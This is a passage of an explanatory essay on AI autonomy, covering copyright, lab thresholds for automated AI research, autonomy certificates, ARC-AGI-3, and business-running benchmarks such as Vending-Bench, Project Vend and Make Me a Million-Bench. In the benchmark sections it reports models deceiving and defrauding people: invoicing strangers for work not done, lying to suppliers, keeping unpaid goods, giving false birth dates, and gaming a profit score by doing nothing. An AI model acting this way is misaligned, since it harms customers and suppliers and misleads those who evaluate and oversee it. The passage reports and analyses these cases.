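Courts have recognised photographers as authors since the nineteenth century, even though a photographer may do no more than press a button, so one could reasonably object that writing a prompt should count as authorship too. The US Copyright Office essentially answers that a photographer's choices of pose, light and framing determine the picture in a way that a prompt does not. This depends on the technology, and the Office left open the possibility that future systems will give users enough control through prompts alone.

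Stephen Thaler applied for copyright in a picture and named a machine as its only author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court ruled against him in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later. The appeals court held that a machine cannot be an author, but it did not decide how much a person must do to qualify as an author. That question is at issue in *Allen v. Perlmutter*, filed in a Colorado federal court in 2024, in which Allen claims to be the author and cites his hundreds of prompts as evidence.

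People can also gain copyright through what they do after the first output. The day after publishing its report, the Office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, an image whose maker had repeatedly selected regions for an AI system to fill in again. The registration covers the human selection and arrangement of the generated parts, but not the parts themselves.

### Thresholds for automated AI research

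AI companies have safety policies that require extra precautions once their models reach certain thresholds. One concern is that AI could take over AI research, after which models might improve faster than people can make them safe. A threshold for this could be about autonomy (the AI does the research without people) or about pace (research speeds up, whoever does it). Anthropic's policy of February 2026, OpenAI's of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's of September 2025 combine the two in different ways:

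| Threshold | What has to happen | Must AI work without human help? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams | No, acceleration is enough |
| OpenAI, "High" | The effect is like giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | No |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | AI is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Not by the second route |
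| DeepMind, acceleration | The use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | No |
| DeepMind, automation | AI can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that improves AI, at a similar cost | Yes |

Suppose a researcher tells a system to "make the next model better", and it does the whole project alone. If the system can replace any team that does this kind of work, at a similar cost, it meets DeepMind's automation threshold. If the project takes it ten years, it may not meet any of the thresholds for pace.

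Research can also speed up greatly while people still do part of it. As with the forty-hour job, a fivefold saving in human time requires AI to do at least 80% of the hours, since $1/(1-0.8) = 5$. If researchers' time were the only limit on progress, OpenAI could reach "Critical" by the second route with people still doing a fifth of the work. Computing power is another limit, so AI's share would probably have to be higher. A threshold that required full automation would miss this case. A single human approval could also keep a system below that threshold without making it much safer.

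Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy relied more on autonomy and included a threshold for AI that could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company. The current threshold for AI-accelerated progress applies whether Anthropic has observed the acceleration or only expects it.

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated in its amended S-1, a filing with the US securities regulator, that it had met this threshold. The company said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The statement is therefore a judgment about the future pace of research, not evidence that Claude can already carry out a research programme from one command. The company could make it while its staff were still closely involved in the work.

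### Certificates for autonomy

Most of these rules divide systems into two groups. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that governance needs finer distinctions, because a single standard for very different agents will either restrict harmless ones or leave dangerous ones with too little oversight. Feng and colleagues propose using their own five levels for this purpose, through *autonomy certificates*.

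A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. To get one, a developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The outside body, which might be a government agency, a company or a nonprofit such as METR, would run its own private tests and then issue the certificate or send the case back. Other developers and agents could read the certificate before working with the agent. For example, someone building a team of agents could avoid filling it with level 1 agents, which would all wait for an operator to give them work.

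The proposal's main practical difficulty is that a certificate covers the agent only as the outside body tested it. Feng and colleagues accept that adding a single tool, such as one that can change a database, may alter when the agent consults its user and so invalidate the certificate. Moving the agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard could do the same. The developer would then have to apply again, though a minor change might get a faster review.

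Directive 3000.09 similarly requires a new review of a weapon if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings become substantially different from what officials approved. This rule is easier to apply to a missile than to a software agent, whose developers may change its model or prompts every few weeks. An agent that can write and run code can also make new tools for itself, so the outside body would have to certify the tools it might build as well as the tools it already has.

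It is also hard to show that an agent will go "no higher" than a given level. Testers can watch a level 4 agent request approval a thousand times and still not know that it will do so the next time. A guarantee would be more convincing if the software around the agent blocked the action until someone approved it, because the guarantee would not depend on the agent requesting approval.

An agent's user can be another AI system, so two agents with level 3 certificates could consult each other with no human involved. The Pentagon's definition avoids this by requiring the operator to be a person. A certificate meant to guarantee human oversight would also have to specify that the user is a person.

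### What one approval changes

One way to see why these rules differ is to take a system that does everything from one command and add a single click, with which a person approves the result before it takes effect:

| Rule | One command and no further help | With one human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous, if the weapon selects the target | Semi-autonomous, if the person controls the choice of each target |
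| EU AI Act definition | An AI system, if it infers its outputs | No change |
| US copyright | The user is not the author | No change |
| Threshold for full automation | Possibly met | Arguably not met |
| Threshold for faster research | Met if progress speeds up enough | Almost no change |
| Autonomy certificate | Level 5, if the user has only an off-switch | Level 4 |

Human approval matters most for weapons because the concern is danger. A person who can refuse a strike may prevent a death, even if they do nothing to help the weapon find and hit its target. If they approve every strike without checking it, the weapon's classification is still formally correct, but their approval no longer protects anyone.

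Copyright depends on authorship. Approving a finished AI-generated picture does not make a person its author, because approval does not change how the picture looks. If the person repaints the sky, copyright can protect that change, even though it does not make the picture safer.

A click takes seconds and hardly slows research, so a company worried about falling behind its own models has good reason to measure the pace of research directly. The EU definition has a different purpose, to determine whether the Act applies at all. A low threshold makes sense there because the strictest obligations depend on what people use the system for.

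These differences also give people reasons to describe the same work differently. A studio that makes pictures with an AI agent will want to emphasise its artists' contribution when it applies for copyright, but may prefer to mention only the one-line command when it advertises the agent to customers.

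## Does success from a short request show general intelligence?

A studio that advertises an agent as working from a one-line command implies that the agent can work out the rest. It is tempting to go further and treat success from a short request as a sign of general intelligence, meaning competence across the range of cognitive tasks that people can do. The argument is roughly:

1. A short request leaves most of the decisions about a task open.
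2. Making those decisions well, across unfamiliar tasks, takes broad knowledge and planning.
3. Nobody except the system made them.
4. Success is therefore evidence that the system has general intelligence.

How strong this evidence is depends on how easily a system without general intelligence could also have succeeded. A standard way to express this is the likelihood ratio:

$$L = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid \text{general intelligence})}{P(\text{success} \mid \text{no general intelligence})}$$

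Let $L$ be the probability of success if the system has general intelligence, divided by the probability of success if it doesn't. Success multiplies the odds that the system has general intelligence by $L$, so it raises them tenfold if $L = 10$ and is no evidence if $L = 1$.

### Requests that leave little to decide

"Maintain temperature at 21 °C" leaves so narrow an abstraction gap that practically any thermostat succeeds, so $L$ is about 1.

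A dishwasher does a whole task from one simple request. Its user presses a button, and the machine fills with water, heats it, releases the detergent, sprays, drains and dries. Engineers fixed these steps before the machine left the factory, so neither the user nor the machine decides them. A basic dishwasher runs the same cycle even if the racks are empty.

One way to tell how much a system decided for itself is to ask whether it would have acted differently in different circumstances. A driverless car changes lanes to avoid a closure only if there is one, so nobody can have planned that lane change before the trip.

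### One command, one kind of task

A chess engine has far more to decide. A typical position allows about 30 legal moves, so an engine that makes 40 moves in a game picks one of roughly $30^{40} \approx 10^{59}$ possible sequences. Its user only has to start the game. But Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, could only play chess.

By itself, a win against a world champion may be evidence against general intelligence. Almost everyone with general intelligence would lose that game, but a good specialised engine would win it, so $L$ is well below 1.

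GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's proof of the cycle double cover conjecture from one message is a more impressive success, but it is still in one field. The model can also write code and summarise reports, but the evidence for that comes from other tasks. Molina notes that an agent's degree of intelligence may depend on both the diversity of tasks it can perform and how well it performs them, although diversity is hard to evaluate.

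Success on several different kinds of task can be much stronger evidence of general intelligence than success on one. Suppose, for illustration, that a generally intelligent system has an 80% chance of succeeding at any kind of task, and that a specialised system has a 10% chance outside its speciality. Each success outside the speciality then has a likelihood ratio of $L = 8$, and four of them together have $L = 8^4 = 4096$. But multiplying the ratios is valid only if the successes are independent. If one trick works on all four tasks, four successes are hardly better evidence than one.

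### Skill that developers bought in advance

Even if a system succeeds at many kinds of task with no user input after the request, much of its success may come from work its developers did beforehand. François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI tests described below, made this objection in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce almost any level of skill with built-in knowledge and enough training data. He instead measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets.

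Suppose two agents receive the request "get me to Lisbon by Friday", and both buy a suitable ticket. One has trained on a million flight bookings, while the other has never seen a booking website and works out how to use one as it goes. Only the second agent has shown that it can handle something new, even though the request and the result were the same.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the latest of Chollet's tests, describes an extreme example. The Foundation released a program that scores 100% on the test's public games by replaying moves that people had made. The program needs no help after the command to start, but it would be useless on any other game.

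One could reply that people also acquire skill through training. A surgeon trains for more than a decade, and few people would say this shows that surgeons lack intelligence. If an AI system had trained on every kind of work that people do, its users might not care how it became competent.

How strong this reply is depends on what general intelligence means. If it means competence across a wide range of tasks, a system could acquire it entirely through training, and Chollet's objection would not apply to the finished system. If it means the ability to learn, as it does for the ARC Prize Foundation, the same system might still have very little of it. Even on the first definition, the objection weakens the evidence from tests. Nobody can test every task, so calling a system general means predicting how it will do on untested tasks, and skill that comes from training on the tested tasks is a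 poor basis for that prediction.

Evaluators can make the test harder to pass without general intelligence. They can require many kinds of task, which rules out a chess engine, and use tasks the developers have never seen. They can also count the harness, the software around the model, as part of what is being tested, so that a developer can't put the answers there and credit the model.

Keeping tasks unseen is difficult, because new tasks may closely resemble old ones. In the first two ARC-AGI tests, the solver had to infer a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. The ARC Prize Foundation kept the official test puzzles private, but a developer could generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on them. The Foundation believes something like this happened, intentionally or not. While solving one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think described the number 3 as green and the number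 6 as magenta. ARC-AGI uses these colours for those numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the name of the test.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the Foundation released in March 2026, consists of 135 turn-based games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or, in some games, select a cell. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, such as green for "go". Players should need only very basic knowledge, such as the fact that objects persist and can collide.

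An AI model gets a 40-word prompt that begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and otherwise explains only how to submit a move. The prompt doesn't give the rules, so the model has to find out what the keys do and what counts as winning. This is about as little direction as a request can give, since the model has to work out the specific goal as well as how to reach it.

Ten members of the public tried each game without instructions, and the Foundation kept only the games that at least two of them finished. This is what the Foundation means when it says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but a typical person would probably fail some of them.

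The score depends on how few actions the player takes. If a person needs $h$ actions to finish a level and the AI needs $a$, the AI's score for that level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

so an AI that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%. (The Foundation limits the credit for beating the person.) The person in this comparison is roughly the median of those who finished the level. Later levels count for more, and in a game with five levels, the first contributes only a fifteenth of the total.

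In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.5%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.4%. For comparison, a model that finished only the introductory level of every five-level game, and took four times as many actions as a person, would score $\frac{1}{15} \times \left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^2 \approx 0.4\%$.

The official leaderboard gives every model the same prompt and no added tools, because the Foundation had seen how much a harness could raise scores. Researchers at Duke University built a harness that let a model run code to search its record of earlier moves. This harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the model scored 0% on another game with or without it. The Foundation concluded that success with a harness built around known games doesn't carry over to unknown ones.

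### The same model with two scores

Scores rose quickly after March. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted that month in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026).

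Both runs used the same model, Astra, so the extra 29.7 points seem to come from the setup. A user who saw only the request and the result could not have known this. The setup also affects which model looks better, because Astra is behind Fable on the standard setup but has a perfect score on its own setup.

Whether the adapted setup counts as help depends on what it adds. If it lets the model keep its own notes from one turn to the next, that is like giving a person a pencil, and the 100% is a fair measure of what the system can do. If it contains strategies for grid games, people have supplied part of the skill, and the 70.3% is more informative. The setup was adapted for a company's models, not for particular games, which makes the first possibility somewhat more likely.

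Under the rule for counting context, the setup is part of the system if it would be the same for other unfamiliar tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation expects the best general ideas from harnesses to end up inside models. It cites step-by-step reasoning, which began as a prompting technique and later became part of OpenAI's o1. If the same happens here, a future model could score 100% on the standard setup, and the improvement would not be considered help.

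Developers could still have trained their models on large numbers of similar games, and the Foundation can't inspect what happens behind a company's interface. The rise from under 1% to 79% in eight months could therefore come from better general reasoning, targeted training or both. The games also share a format, so successes on dozens of them aren't independent. Astra's result is strong evidence that it can learn unfamiliar grid games about as efficiently as people do, but weaker evidence that it could learn an unfamiliar job.

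### Suleyman's million dollars

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now heads Microsoft AI, has proposed a test that looks much more like a job. Fortune (2023) reported it as a "modern Turing test", after Alan Turing's proposal to judge machines by whether their conversation could pass for a person's. Suleyman wanted to measure what AI can do rather than what it can say.

Mantic's *Will AI make a net income of at least $1 mln* quotes a single instruction to an AI from Suleyman's July 2023 article in MIT Technology Review. The instruction begins "Go make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months" and allows an investment of $100,000. To succeed, the AI would have to research and design a product, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run a marketing campaign.

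Suleyman's test deliberately uses the end-to-end criterion. The instruction specifies the result, the budget, the kind of business and a rough deadline, and leaves nearly everything else to the AI. Suleyman allows some human help, such as verifying a bank account or signing legal documents, according to a column reposted by Today in the Markets. This help hardly weakens the test because it provides authority rather than business skill.

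The test also requires several different abilities. A program that could only set prices or write advertisements would fail, because the task also includes finding a factory to make the product. $L$ is therefore probably much higher than for a chess game. But Suleyman does not present the test as proof of general intelligence. Agarwal (2026), in *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*, reports that Suleyman regards passing it as a milestone on the way to general intelligence, called "artificial capable intelligence".

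By January 2026, Suleyman's wording required the AI to make the money "legally". Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a later experiment in which the company gave seven models $300 each, an unlocked computer and the instruction to "make as much money as possible". One model, Qwen 3.8, billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done. The company voided the invoices, and all seven models ended the 72-hour experiment with no revenue. If the strangers had paid, a test that counted only money would have treated the fraud as success.

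### A simulated vending machine

Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, has run the trials closest to Suleyman's test, starting with a much smaller business. In its Vending-Bench simulation, a model manages one vending machine. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) found that each step was simple but that every model had runs that went badly wrong. Some models misread delivery schedules or forgot their orders, and then rarely recovered. The failures were not clearly linked to the model's memory filling up.

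Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the harder current version. The model starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. It finds suppliers online, negotiates by email, stocks the vending machine and sets prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late and customers demand refunds. According to the prompt, the company the model works for "will not provide any additional help or support".

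GPT-6 Astra has the highest average balance on the leaderboard, about $15,500. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026). Epoch AI reports that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, roughly four times Astra's average.

Running the machine alone for a year takes planning and consistency, but the request leaves fewer decisions to the model than Suleyman's does. The prompt specifies the business, the city and the location, and includes instructions to buy popular products from wholesalers. Andon Labs also built the tools for taking notes and setting reminders. A high score therefore shows that a model can manage a business somebody else designed.

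The score can also include profits from dishonesty. Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged about 21% less than it really had. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for. Dishonesty wasn't necessary for a high score, though, since GPT-6 Astra got one and, according to Andon Labs, never lied.

### A real shop with human staff

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same idea with real customers. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Claudius chose the stock, set prices and answered customers. Andon Labs employees restocked the shelves for an hourly fee and, without Claudius knowing, also played the wholesaler.

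The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. Claudius also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and customers persuaded it to give them discounts. After an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its staff discount, it announced that it would end discount codes, but it brought them back within days.

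The second phase went better. By the end, weeks with a loss had largely disappeared and the business had expanded to New York and London, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025). Anthropic had switched to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, but it had also given Claudius a web browser, a customer database and a display of what each item had cost. One of the most effective changes was a procedure that required Claudius to check prices and delivery times before making an offer.

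This makes the improvement hard to interpret, for the reason Chollet gives. It may have come from the better models' understanding of business, or from the understanding that people wrote into the procedure. Running the old model with the new tools, and the new model with the old tools, would help separate the two effects.

While the shop was open, people also restocked the fridge. This was physical work that required no business judgement, so Claudius's need for help with it is little evidence about its intelligence. A human also checked each purchase, because Anthropic had not given Claudius a way to pay. In other cases, people did supply judgement. For example, Claudius and a second agent, which acted as chief executive, were ready to sign a contract fixing the future price of onions until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Anthropic concluded that the agents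 still needed "a great deal of human support".

Anthropic didn't publish a count of these interventions, so it is unclear how the shop would have done without them. Futurism reported that in a trial at a newspaper's office, an agent with $1,000 ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

### Fifteen businesses and twelve sales

The latest trial is much closer to Suleyman's. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models invent their own businesses and compete for profit in the real world. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three models each started five businesses on November 30, 2026, with $1,000 per business. The models had bank accounts, debit cards, web hosting and email, and could create other agents to help. The rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required delivery within 24 hours.

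All 15 businesses lost money:

| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Astra came first without selling anything. It spent only $65 per business on advertising, and Andon Labs credited its win to "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". That strategy may well have been the best choice under the scoring, but it isn't what someone who asks for a profitable business wants. Suleyman's test avoids the problem because an AI that does nothing can't reach $1 million.

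Fable was the only model that made steady sales, mostly of energy reports for builders and programmes for funerals. About 1.7% of people who clicked on its advertisements bought something, while about 4% is typical for businesses run by people.

The models also differed in how much help they sought. Faisal writes that the rules allowed no human help, but that Astra filed 21 requests for it. Neon did some tasks itself that the other models passed to a human. It was the most independent model and lost the most money. Part of its independence came from things it should not have done, which included entering false birth dates on two sign-up forms and promising customers things it didn't yet have.

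Within about a month, Astra got a perfect score on unfamiliar games and made no sales in business, so the first does not guarantee sales. The losses do not show that these models would fail with $100,000 and several months, since three days is a short time to build a business and five businesses per model is a small sample.

### What a million dollars would show

If an AI passed Suleyman's test, it would have coordinated many different kinds of work over months, and mistakes would have cost it real money. This would be very hard to fake without broad abilities. Passing the test would be better evidence of general intelligence than proving a theorem or winning a chess game.

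A single success could still be luck. If an agent had a 0.5% chance of making the million and 1,000 people each tried it once, the chance of at least one success would be about 99%, and few people would hear about the failures.

Developers could also produce this kind of skill by training a model on thousands of simulated shops, then adding a harness with a list of reliable factories and a procedure for choosing products. The user would still type one sentence. The system would be very valuable for running a shop, but its success there would be little evidence that it could diagnose a patient or teach a class.

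Profit also depends on competitors. The first agent to find an unmet demand might make a large profit, but the thousandth copy of that agent would find the same demand and have to cut its prices. The later copies would be far less likely to pass, even though they are just as intelligent as the first.

Suleyman's test would be better evidence of general intelligence if an outside evaluator chose the business after the developers had finished the agent. The evaluator might pick an online shop one month, a translation agency the next and a tour company after that, keeping the harness the same and publishing every result. This would prevent developers from tailoring the agent to one particular business, though they could still prepare it for business in general.

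## Can a system be generally intelligent and still need help?

Running a profitable shop by itself would be some evidence that an AI is generally intelligent, and repeatedly needing its owner's help might seem to be evidence against it. A stronger claim is that being able to work from a brief request is a *necessary* condition for general intelligence.

The argument starts from the idea that general intelligence is the ability to do the cognitive tasks that people can do. People can finish a lot of work from a brief instruction. For example, a manager can tell an assistant to "book somewhere for the team lunch" and expect a booking. If a system can book the lunch only when someone breaks the job into steps, compares the restaurants and notices that one is closed on Mondays, that person has done part of the thinking, and the system alone can't do what the assistant can.

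In *From Here to Human-Level AI*, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, similarly objects that many people have redefined AI by "relegating to humans parts of the task" that a human-level program would have to do. By this standard, a program that diagnoses diseases from a list of symptoms does only part of the task, because a doctor must still decide which of the patient's remarks belong on the list.

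*Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) points out that driverless taxis could never serve the public efficiently if riders had to specify every action. The taxis also have to make split-second decisions to avoid accidents. A system that needs help with such decisions can't do the task even with a helper on call, because the help would come too late.

However, a necessary condition allows no exceptions. Just as success can be evidence for general intelligence, needing help can be evidence against it, and its strength depends on the ratio

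$$\frac{P(\text{needs help} \mid \text{general intelligence})}{P(\text{needs help} \mid \text{no general intelligence})}$$

If general intelligence required the ability to work from minimal input, the numerator of this fraction would be zero, and a single task that a system couldn't do without help would rule out general intelligence. But if generally intelligent systems needed help with 60% of tasks and other systems with 90%, the fraction would be about 0.67, so needing help once would be only weak evidence against general intelligence.

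### Definitions that require autonomy

Some definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) settle the matter by including autonomy. The charter that OpenAI wrote in 2018 defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system that outperformed people only under constant guidance would not qualify. The charter doesn't explain why it includes autonomy, but its main concern is how AGI will affect humanity, and a system that works without people could affect society much more than one that needs an operator. (OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published new principles in 2026 that focus more on the present, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).)

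Grace and colleagues ask AI researchers when "unaided machines" will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Without the word "unaided", a machine that did nine-tenths of each task and left the hardest tenth to a person might count, and the question would be about teams of people and machines. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) gives the median forecast as 2047. The researchers did not expect even odds of the full automation of labour until 2116. These forecasts come from a 2023 survey and are now out of date, but the 69-year gap between two similar milestones suggests that the answers depend heavily on the wording.

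*Exploring Human-Machine Coexistence in Symmetrical Reality* (2026) sets a stronger requirement. Drawing on earlier research, it lists three things a machine must do to reach AGI: act on values, transfer its abilities between tasks and generate tasks for itself. Generating tasks is closer to choosing one's own goals than to working without help. This seems too much to require of a general intelligence, because an accountant who does only what clients request can still be highly intelligent.

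### Definitions that leave autonomy out

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind grade AI systems on how well they perform and how many kinds of task they can do, and put autonomy on a separate scale. Morris said the team focused on what an AI can do rather than how it does it, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* The team classed ChatGPT as "emerging AGI" because it was at least as good as an unskilled person at a wide range of nonphysical tasks, including learning new skills.

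One reason to keep autonomy separate from intelligence is that developers can change a system's autonomy without changing its model. If autonomy were part of intelligence, requiring a user to press a button before each payment would make the system less intelligent.

A 2025 proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues scores cognitive abilities instead. According to Aguilera Briones, it uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a psychological model of human abilities, and compares systems with a well-educated adult. Intelligence tests for people work in much the same way. An examiner chooses every question, and needing an examiner does not count as a lack of intelligence.

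Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks, of the University of California San Diego, argue in a *Nature* comment that current language models already have general intelligence. According to Erika Johnson's account for the university, they think that greater autonomy does not add to a system's intelligence, though it makes responsible design more urgent. They cite the physicist Stephen Hawking to argue that intelligence doesn't require a body that can move. Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, and depended on other people for most physical tasks. If needing that help didn't make Hawking less intelligent, then only a need for help with thinking could count against a system's intelligence.

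Suppose an agent can do any job better and more cheaply than people, but works only on request and asks its user one question a day. The definitions give different verdicts:

| Definition | Is the agent generally intelligent? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Probably, since "highly autonomous" seems to allow an occasional question |
| Surveys by Grace and colleagues | Not if an answer counts as aid |
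| *Symmetrical Reality* | No, because it doesn't generate its own tasks |
| Morris and colleagues | Yes |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Probably, since the question doesn't lower its abilities |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes |

Aguilera Briones does not take a side on whether AGI must be autonomous, but argues that a definition must state whether it requires autonomy. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether results count when a person had to prompt the system for them. Aguilera Briones gives OpenAI's charter only a middling score on this point. The charter's definition contains the word "autonomous" but doesn't specify whether an AGI has to set its own goals or merely work without supervision.

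### A new employee

A new employee at an insurance company is generally intelligent but can't yet process a claim. They need a login, an explanation of the company's rules, and a colleague to ask when a claim doesn't fit those rules. Needing this help doesn't rule out general intelligence, because most people need similar help when they start a job and stop needing it within a few months without becoming more intelligent.

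This is a serious problem for the necessity argument, because people can complete work from a brief instruction only if they already have the relevant training and background. The assistant who books the team lunch knows the budget and who is vegetarian, and may have learned both by asking.

A defender of the argument could point out that the employee soon needs less help. Suppose a colleague spends ten hours helping the employee in the first week, and half as much in each week after that. The total never exceeds

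$$10 + 5 + 2.5 + \dots = 20 \text{ hours}$$

An AI system that forgets every explanation and needs the same two hours of help each week will have needed 20 hours after ten weeks and will keep needing more, although it looks far more independent at first.

How quickly a system's need for help falls is therefore better evidence of its intelligence than how much help it needs on the first day. For the same reason, the ability tests are somewhat relevant to autonomy. Hendrycks and colleagues found that the systems they tested were strong where knowledge mattered but critically weak at storing long-term memories. Such a system can't learn a job the way a new employee does. Developers can partly make up for this with a harness that saves notes, but the system still has to write down the right things and apply them to cases the notes don't quite cover.

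### Nilsson's employment test

In a 2005 article that Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis* quotes at length, the early AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", in which programs must do jobs that people ordinarily do. The fraction of these jobs they could do acceptably would measure progress towards human-level AI.

The lecture slides *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (Nilsson, 2008) take examples such as paralegal, roofer's helper, marriage counsellor and dishwasher from America's Job Bank, a list of more than 1,500 jobs. Many of these jobs need a body, so the test covers more than cognitive tasks. Nilsson expected colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all of the jobs, and his reply was, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?"

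*What is AGI?* (2013), published by MIRI, a research institute that studies AI risk, notes that Nilsson relaxed the test later in his article, requiring only a demonstration that machines *could* automate the jobs, whether or not anyone used them to do so. One of his reasons was that many jobs will disappear anyway, as buggy whip manufacturing did.

The employment test seems to support the necessity argument, since a program that needs a supervisor at every step isn't doing the job. But in the article's abstract, quoted in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), Nilsson argues for "general-purpose, educable systems" that people can teach to do any of thousands of jobs. They would start with "minimal, although extensive" built-in capabilities and improve by learning. Such a system would need plenty of help at the start of each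 job, just as people do.

Adams and colleagues distinguish teaching a system from reprogramming it. IBM's Watson beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but to use its technology in insurance or a call centre, people would have had to rewrite much of it and score relevant data by hand. Adams and colleagues compare this to performing brain surgery on a person each time they face a new kind of task. An explanation helps only a system that can understand and apply it, whereas reprogramming can make a system work without either ability. A system that needs an explanation may therefore still be generally intelligent, but one that needs its programmers for every new job probably isn't.

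Two other tests that MIRI describes allow very different amounts of help. In the "coffee test", a robot has to go into an average American house and work out how to make coffee, including where to find it and what the buttons on the machine do. In the "robot college student test", proposed by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, a robot enrols at a university, takes classes as people do and earns a degree. The robot can presumably listen to lectures, ask questions and get comments on its essays. MIRI thinks the college test is probably harder, although it allows much more help. We may therefore learn more about a system's intelligence from what it can do with a teacher than from what it can do alone.

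### A fair comparison

An evaluator can judge whether a need for help counts against a system by giving a person the same task, with the same brief, files, software access and chance to ask questions. The evaluator then compares their results and the help they used. If experienced clerks ask an average of three questions before they can settle an unusual claim, a system that asks three has no shortfall, but it would have one if it needed ten corrections on a claim the clerks could settle without help.

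Many tests of AI are less fair than this because they give the system too little help or too much. A test that bans questions can penalise a system for failing where a freelancer would also have failed. A demonstration in which an engineer spends a week adjusting the instructions gives the system help that few new employees get.

The result also depends on which person the system is compared with. Aguilera Briones points out that "better than a human" could mean better than a typical adult, a well-educated adult or an expert, and that each sets a different threshold. Someone with no legal training would need far more help to draft a contract than a paralegal would. For a claim about general intelligence, the best comparison is probably a person with ordinary training for the task, since nobody expects an untrained person to draft contracts unaided.

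MIRI raises a related problem with testing a system on a long list of jobs. No one could pass the vocational exams for all of them, though many unusually able people might pass nearly any one of them given a lifetime to train for it. A system that could already do every job unaided would far exceed human generality. To match a person, a system might only need to be able to learn each job with the training a person would get.

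Even identical conditions may not make the comparison completely fair. In a chapter for the OECD, Ernest Davis warns that tests for people assume that all test-takers share the basic features of human intelligence. A system might read a 500-page claims manual in seconds and then misunderstand an instruction that no clerk would get wrong. A brief written for people will leave out whatever people find obvious, so the system may need help that the clerk doesn't. It is sometimes unclear whether this need shows a lack of intelligence or a lack of background knowledge. One way to find out is to explain the missing point once and then test the system on similar cases.

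### Four reasons for needing help

The insurance company's system might need a person for four different reasons:

| What the system lacks | Example | Does it count against its intelligence? |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | It misreads a policy, and a colleague has to correct it | Yes, if a trained person would have read it correctly |
| Information | Nobody has told it that the rules changed this morning | No |
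| Permission | The software blocks large payments until a manager approves them | No |
| A settled preference | The manager hasn't decided whether to favour quick settlements or low ones | No |

Suppose the system needs a person's help with 40 claims out of 100. The manager approves payments for 20, supplies missing facts for 12, makes a policy decision for four and corrects mistakes in four. A good clerk working under the same rules would also have needed the approvals, facts and policy decisions, which account for 36 of the 40 claims. Only the four corrections are evidence against the system's intelligence, so counting all 40 interventions as failures would be misleading.

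These reasons can be hard to tell apart. A system that asks for a fact it could have found in its own files lacks ability, and so does one that invents a policy number instead of asking for it.

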